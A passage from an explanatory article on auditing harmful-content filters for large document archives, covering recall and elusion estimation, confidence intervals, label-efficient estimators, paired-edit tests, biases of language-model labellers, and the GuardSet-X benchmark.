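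Changing the training worked better, with an average ECE of 7.9%. For each version of a case, Pham and colleagues pushed the model's confidence towards the average probability it gave the correct label in the other formats. They penalised overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. A developer could try this with institutional text, for example by writing one threat as a comment, a police report and a witness statement. But the method groups only versions with the same correct label, so it could not pair an abusive comment with a tribunal's harmless quotation of it.

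## Testing a filter on documents it was not trained on

Thresholds and confidence scores often fail on new kinds of text, so the owner of an archive needs labeled documents from that archive. A few hundred labels give a fair estimate of a filter's precision. Recall is much harder to measure because the harmful documents that the filter misses are scattered among many more harmless ones. Some methods need few or no labels, but several of them assume that the correct label for a text never changes, which can be false when the text is quoted.

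### Defining harm and drawing the sample

A test starts with a written definition of harm for the type of document. For a court archive, the testers have to decide whether a quoted slur, a racist statute or a graphic description of an injury counts as harmful. Two experts can then label a small pilot set independently. Their disagreements will show where the definition needs another rule or example.

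The main sample has to include documents that the filter did not flag. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels on flagged documents alone can't put an upper limit on how many harmful documents the filter missed. Even if experts labeled every flagged document, their labels would be the same whether none or all of the unflagged documents were harmful. In the paper's example, a keyword list selects sentences about diversity from annual reports, and the people who label those sentences never see the ones the list missed.

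It also helps to divide the archive by document type, length and score, and to sample each group separately. Transcripts and contracts may have very different error rates, and a simple random sample might contain hardly any transcripts. With separate samples, the estimated number of harmful documents in each group is

group size × share of the group's sample that is harmful

and the total for the archive is the sum over the groups.

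Very long documents make this slow. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to read 1,000 reports of 50,000 words. Reading one random 256-word chunk from each would take about 17 hours, but if a harmful report has only one harmful chunk out of 196, a random chunk has a 99.5% chance of missing it. Experts could use keyword searches and several classifiers to find suspicious passages, but they would miss any harmful passage that none of those tools flagged.

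### Estimating recall from two samples

Suppose a filter flags 2,000 documents in an archive of 100,000. Experts read 200 of the flagged documents and find 120 harmful. They also read 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged documents and find 2 harmful.

- Harmful documents flagged: 2,000 × 120/200 = 1,200
- Harmful documents missed: 98,000 × 2/1,000 = 196
- Recall: 1,200 / (1,200 + 196) = 86%

Precision is 60%, with a 95% interval from 53% to 67%. The recall estimate is much less certain because it depends on only two missed documents.

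An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval shows how uncertain this estimate is. Its upper end is the rate of harmful documents at which a sample of 1,000 would have a 2.5% chance of containing two or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which the sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing two or more. Here the interval runs from 0.024% to 0.72%, or from 24 to 706 missed documents. Even if the figure of 1,200 were exactly right, recall could be anywhere from 63% to 98%. Allowing for uncertainty in the flagged sample as well reduces the lower end of the recall range to about 60%.

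These intervals assume that the experts make no mistakes. If they mislabeled one in 500 harmless documents as harmful, they would label about two documents in the second sample harmful even if the filter had missed nothing. A second expert should therefore check every harmful label among the unflagged documents. Experts may also overlook a harmful passage in a long report, which would make the filter's recall look too high.

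Many audits use a simpler interval: the estimate plus or minus a margin based on the normal distribution. In this example, the lower end of that interval would be below zero missed documents. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) tested the method on simulated legal searches, where its 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. In a real search from a 2009 research competition, it gave an interval of 49% to 107% for one team's recall. A Bayesian method that Webber recommends gave 45% to 93%.

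Small samples can also make recall look better than it is. In one of Webber's examples, the true recall was 25%, but the average estimate from samples of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged documents was 31%. If the unflagged sample contains nothing harmful, the estimated recall is 100%, so people who test their own filter have an incentive to read as few unflagged documents as possible. To narrow the interval for recall, Webber suggests using about 20% of the labels on flagged documents and 80% on unflagged ones, though this makes precision harder to estimate. The 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged documents in the earlier example are close to that split.

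### Sampling by score

Missed documents often score just below the threshold, so experts are more likely to find them there. Suppose 8,000 of the unflagged documents have middling scores and the other 90,000 have very low ones. Experts read 500 from each group and find 12 harmful documents in the first and none in the second. The estimated number missed is 8,000 × 12/500 = 192, so estimated recall is again about 86%.

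The estimate now depends on 12 harmful documents instead of two. The exact interval for the middling group runs from about 100 to 332 missed documents. If the low-scoring group contained nothing harmful, recall would be between 78% and 92%, a much narrower range than 63% to 98%.

But the other 89,500 documents may include harmful ones, even though none were found in the 500. The exact upper limit is 0.74%, or about 660 harmful documents. If there are that many, recall could be as low as 55%. Sampling by score made the likely estimate more precise, but the worst case is slightly worse than before because experts read fewer low-scoring documents.

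Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no better design can avoid this problem entirely. To rule out m missed documents among N unflagged ones, auditors need a number of labels roughly proportional to N/m, even if they choose each document based on earlier results. To rule out 100 missed documents among 98,000, they would need a random sample of about 2,900 documents, none of them harmful.

An auditor with good reason to trust very low scores can accept the narrower range. That trust may be misplaced for institutional documents, because low-scoring text may include hostility expressed in polite, formal prose.

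### Elusion tests in legal searches

Lawyers face the same sampling problem in electronic discovery, in which one side of a lawsuit searches its files for documents relevant to the case. They often use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from their decisions and ranks the remaining documents. When they stop reading, they can run an elusion test, which uses a random sample of the unread documents to estimate the elusion rate, the share of those documents that are relevant.

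In the worked example, the elusion rate is 0.2%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes elusion as precision in the unreviewed documents and notes that it is used mostly in law. The elusion test is simpler than estimating recall because it needs only one sample.

A filter can have a low elusion rate and still have low recall. If 0.2% of an archive is harmful, a filter that flags nothing has an elusion rate of 0.2% and a recall of zero, yet it would pass a test that allowed an elusion rate of 0.5%. An archive owner should therefore report the estimated number of harmful documents missed alongside the number found.

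Estimating recall directly takes a large sample when harmful documents are rare. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that the necessary sample size is inversely proportional to prevalence. Estimating recall to within 5 percentage points takes up to about 385 harmful documents. If 1.4% of an archive is harmful, as in the example, a simple random sample would need about 27,500 documents to include that many.

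*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses sellers and commentators of grossly exaggerating how precisely such samples measure recall. One cause is that they calculate a margin of error for the whole sample and then quote it for recall, which depends only on the relevant documents. The paper also criticises people who test the software but not the keyword search that came before it. The same problem can arise in testing a training-data filter that starts with a keyword list, so its recall has to be calculated over all harmful documents, including those the list never passed to the classifier.

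### Resetting the threshold and testing again

The owner can also use the labelled sample to choose a new threshold. But that sample then can't give a fair estimate of how well the threshold works, because the owner chose it partly for its results on those documents. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold with one sample and test it with another.

Lewis and colleagues analyse a common version of this mistake. Reviewers repeatedly check their progress against one labelled sample and stop as soon as estimated recall reaches the target. Because some of those estimates are too high by chance, reviewers tend to stop before actual recall reaches the target. In a simplified case with a recall target of 50% and ten relevant documents in the sample, actual recall averages about 45% when they stop. This shortfall can matter because courts have penalised parties for missing their stated targets.

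The owner can test several thresholds on the same sample, using a procedure described by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari. The owner first fixes the candidate thresholds and the largest acceptable number of missed documents, then tests the lowest threshold, which flags the most documents. If the exact upper limit on missed documents is acceptable, the owner tests the next threshold up, and continues until one fails. The owner then uses the last threshold that passed.

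Each test can allow a 5% chance of wrongly passing a threshold without raising the overall chance above 5%, because raising the threshold can only increase the number of missed documents. The procedure can therefore choose an unacceptable threshold only if it wrongly passes the lowest unacceptable one, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

If no threshold passes and the owner changes the filter, the next test needs fresh labels. The owner can still use the old labels to improve the filter, but no longer to certify it. An archive should also repeat the test when it adds a new type of document or when the supplier retrains the classifier.

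### Estimates that need few or no labels

Average thresholded confidence predicts a classifier's error rate on new text without needing labels for that text. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) uses labelled text from the original domain to set a confidence cut-off, chosen so that the share of those texts below it equals the classifier's error rate on them. The predicted error rate in the new domain is the share of texts there that fall below the same cut-off.

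Suppose a classifier is wrong on 8% of labelled comments, and its confidence is below 0.75 on 8% of the comments. If its confidence is below 0.75 on 15% of passages from court opinions, the predicted error rate on those passages is 15%. The paper reports that this method works well with modern neural networks in a wide range of settings. The method depends on confidence falling as accuracy falls, and the paper notes that the correct cut-off for the new domain may be different.

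Concept shift breaks this assumption. If a chunk contains only a quoted insult, the classifier will be just as confident as it was about the same insult in a comment. The method will count the verdict as correct even if the quotation is harmless by the archive's standards. Importance weighting fails for the same reason. An overall error rate is also a poor measure of recall when harm is rare.

Another approach is to compare two classifiers' verdicts on the same texts. When they disagree about whether a text is harmful, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 12% of texts, their error rates must add up to at least 12%, so at least one classifier is wrong on 6% or more. Calculating this bound requires no labels, and it holds even under concept shift.

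Estimating accuracy from disagreement requires a stronger assumption. If both classifiers have the same error rate e and their errors are independent, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of texts. A disagreement of 12% then implies an error rate of about 6.4%. But classifiers trained on similar comments may share mistakes, which produce no disagreement, so the true error rate could be much higher.

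Prediction-powered inference uses a model's labels for the whole archive but corrects them with human labels on a random sample. The basic estimate of prevalence is

model's share harmful in the archive + (human share − model's share) in the sample

Suppose a language model labels 3% of an archive harmful. In a random sample of 1,000 documents, the model labels 28 harmful and experts label 12. The correction is 1.2% − 2.8% = −1.6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is that 1.4% of the archive is harmful.

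The correction removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. It also works under concept shift, because the experts label documents from the archive using the archive's definition of harm. It mainly requires a random sample and correct expert labels.

A poor model can still make the estimate less precise. If 10 of the documents in the example are labelled harmful by both the model and the experts, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. Using only the experts' labels would give 0.34. A tuned version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the model. A weight of about 0.36 reduces the standard error to 0.29, so the model saves some labelling, but not much.

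These methods are also less reliable when harm is rare and the sample is small. Yue and Vance simulated audits with 250 human labels each, mostly to estimate trends in online discussions, such as how toxicity changes with the length of a thread. The 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the right answer 89% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time in the worst case. Some of these trends depended heavily on a few comments, which a uniform sample often missed.

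Their own method, Threadsafe, uses the model's scores to decide which comments people should label. It is more likely to select comments that affect the result most and whose labels are hardest to predict, but every comment has some chance of selection. It then weights each human correction by one divided by the comment's chance of selection, which removes the bias from uneven sampling. In simulations with 250 labels, Threadsafe's intervals contained the right answer 95% of the time on average and at least 92% in every case. The simulations did not estimate a filter's recall, so an archive owner may not get exactly the same performance.

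### Planted passages and paired edits

Harm is rare, so researchers can insert it into documents instead of searching for it, as *LongGuard* did by adding harmful passages to Wikipedia text. A paired edit goes further by changing only one feature of a document. If the verdict changes, the cause must be either the edit or randomness in the classifier.

Yue and Vance used paired edits to test whether the word "you" causes false alarms. Claude Haiku labelled the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among clearly non-toxic comments deep in a thread, replacing "you" with third-person words lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. The reverse edit, on comments that originally contained "they", raised the share flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%. Nobody relabelled the edited comments, so Yue and Vance assume that changing the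 pronoun did not change whether people would find a comment toxic.

For institutional documents, paired edits could help separate dilution from proper use of context. A researcher could write one insult as a judge's own statement and as quoted evidence, then score both versions alone and inside a long decision. Here are two possible sets of invented scores:

| Version of the insult | Alone | In a long decision, classifier A | In a long decision, classifier B |
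|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own statement | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Quoted evidence | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Classifier A's score falls by the same amount for both versions, which suggests dilution. Classifier B's score falls only for the quotation, so it seems to use the context correctly. Long documents with only quoted insults would distinguish the two classifiers less clearly.

These tests can't show how often a filter makes mistakes on a real archive. If half the test passages are quotations, the measured error rate depends on that proportion, which may be quite different in the archive. Judges also rarely insult people in their own voice, so some of the edited documents would be unlike anything a court has published. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make a similar point about tests with paraphrases, spelling variants or scanning errors. Any guarantee covers only the kinds of change the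 tester specified.

### Labels made by language models

Using a language model instead of experts to label documents would make large samples affordable, but the test might then measure agreement with the model, as happened with Celadon's labels. Yue and Vance's study is useful because it compares expert and model labels on the same news comments.

The raters labeled 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Haiku flagged 22%. On a smaller sample, Anthropic's larger model Sonnet flagged 27%. Even with thresholds adjusted so that the models flagged as many comments as the raters did, all seven language models tested flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. Stricter standards alone therefore can't explain the difference between the models and the raters.

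Differences in false-positive rates can greatly distort comparisons between types of document. Suppose that 2% of passages are harmful in both annual reports and court transcripts, and a model catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages in the reports and 6% in the transcripts, it will label 2.8% of the reports' passages harmful and 7.7% of the transcripts'. An auditor relying on these labels would wrongly conclude that harmful passages are nearly three times as common in the transcripts.

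Yue and Vance found something similar when they compared news sites. In 74 pairs of sites, the human labels clearly showed which site had the larger share of toxic comments. Haiku's labels reversed the order in 16 of those pairs.

Checking average agreement with people may not reveal a false trend in a model's labels. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies, but Haiku's labels showed a rise of 0.93. Giving Haiku eight labelled examples raised its κ with the raters from 0.25 to 0.27 but made the false rise steeper. Telling the model that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself also made it steeper. A standard correction based on average error rates increased the rise to 2.02 points, because it assumes that the error rates are the same at every level.

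The study did not include court or company documents, where models may have entirely different biases, such as flagging any description of violence. An auditor can look for these biases by having experts label some documents of each type and length, then comparing the model's errors between groups. After that, model labels can help choose documents for experts to label or support prediction-powered inference, but they shouldn't replace the experts' labels in the final estimate.

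### GuardSet-X and benchmarks built from official policies

A ready-made benchmark could save much of this work if its examples resembled the archive. In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built more than 100,000 test items from over 150 policies in eight domains, including law and finance. They distribute the data as PolyGuard, which is also the name of one of the guard models in *LongGuard*.

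The policies for the legal domain are guidance on artificial intelligence from American bar associations, a centre for US state courts and the judiciary of England and Wales. OpenAI's o4-mini model turned them into 200 rules about what language models should not help with, such as forging evidence. It then wrote five malicious and five harmless requests for each rule, 2,000 in total. Adding the model's replies produced 1,658 conversations. The financial domain has 706 rules from five reports by regulators and research bodies, with 7,060 requests and 5,794 conversations.

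The rules therefore come from official documents, but a model wrote the examples to imitate what users might ask a chatbot. None of the legal or financial examples is a court opinion or a company filing. The model was told to make each request as detailed and long as possible, but to fit it on one numbered line. Most are probably a few sentences long, so they can't be used to test whether a filter would catch a harmful passage in a 50,000-word report.

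Kang and colleagues used a model to rewrite the malicious requests, but not the harmless ones, to sound positive and avoid openly harmful wording. A guard model could therefore learn to recognise the style of the rewriting instead of the harmful purpose. For the conversations, they kept only requests that o4-mini had agreed to answer, so some of the replies to malicious requests may be harmless.

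Guard models still differ widely in their scores on the benchmark. On the legal items, IBM's Granite Guardian had the highest F1, at 80%, while Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored below 1%. Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall, at 87%, but its F1 of 62% implies that it also flagged roughly nine in ten harmless items. Only four of the 19 guard models beat the F1 of about 67% that a program would get by flagging every item.

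An archive owner could use these results to decide which guard models to try first. The method of turning policies into specific rules is also worth copying. For example, a court could turn its rules on offensive language into labelling instructions, then have experts apply them to passages from its judgments.
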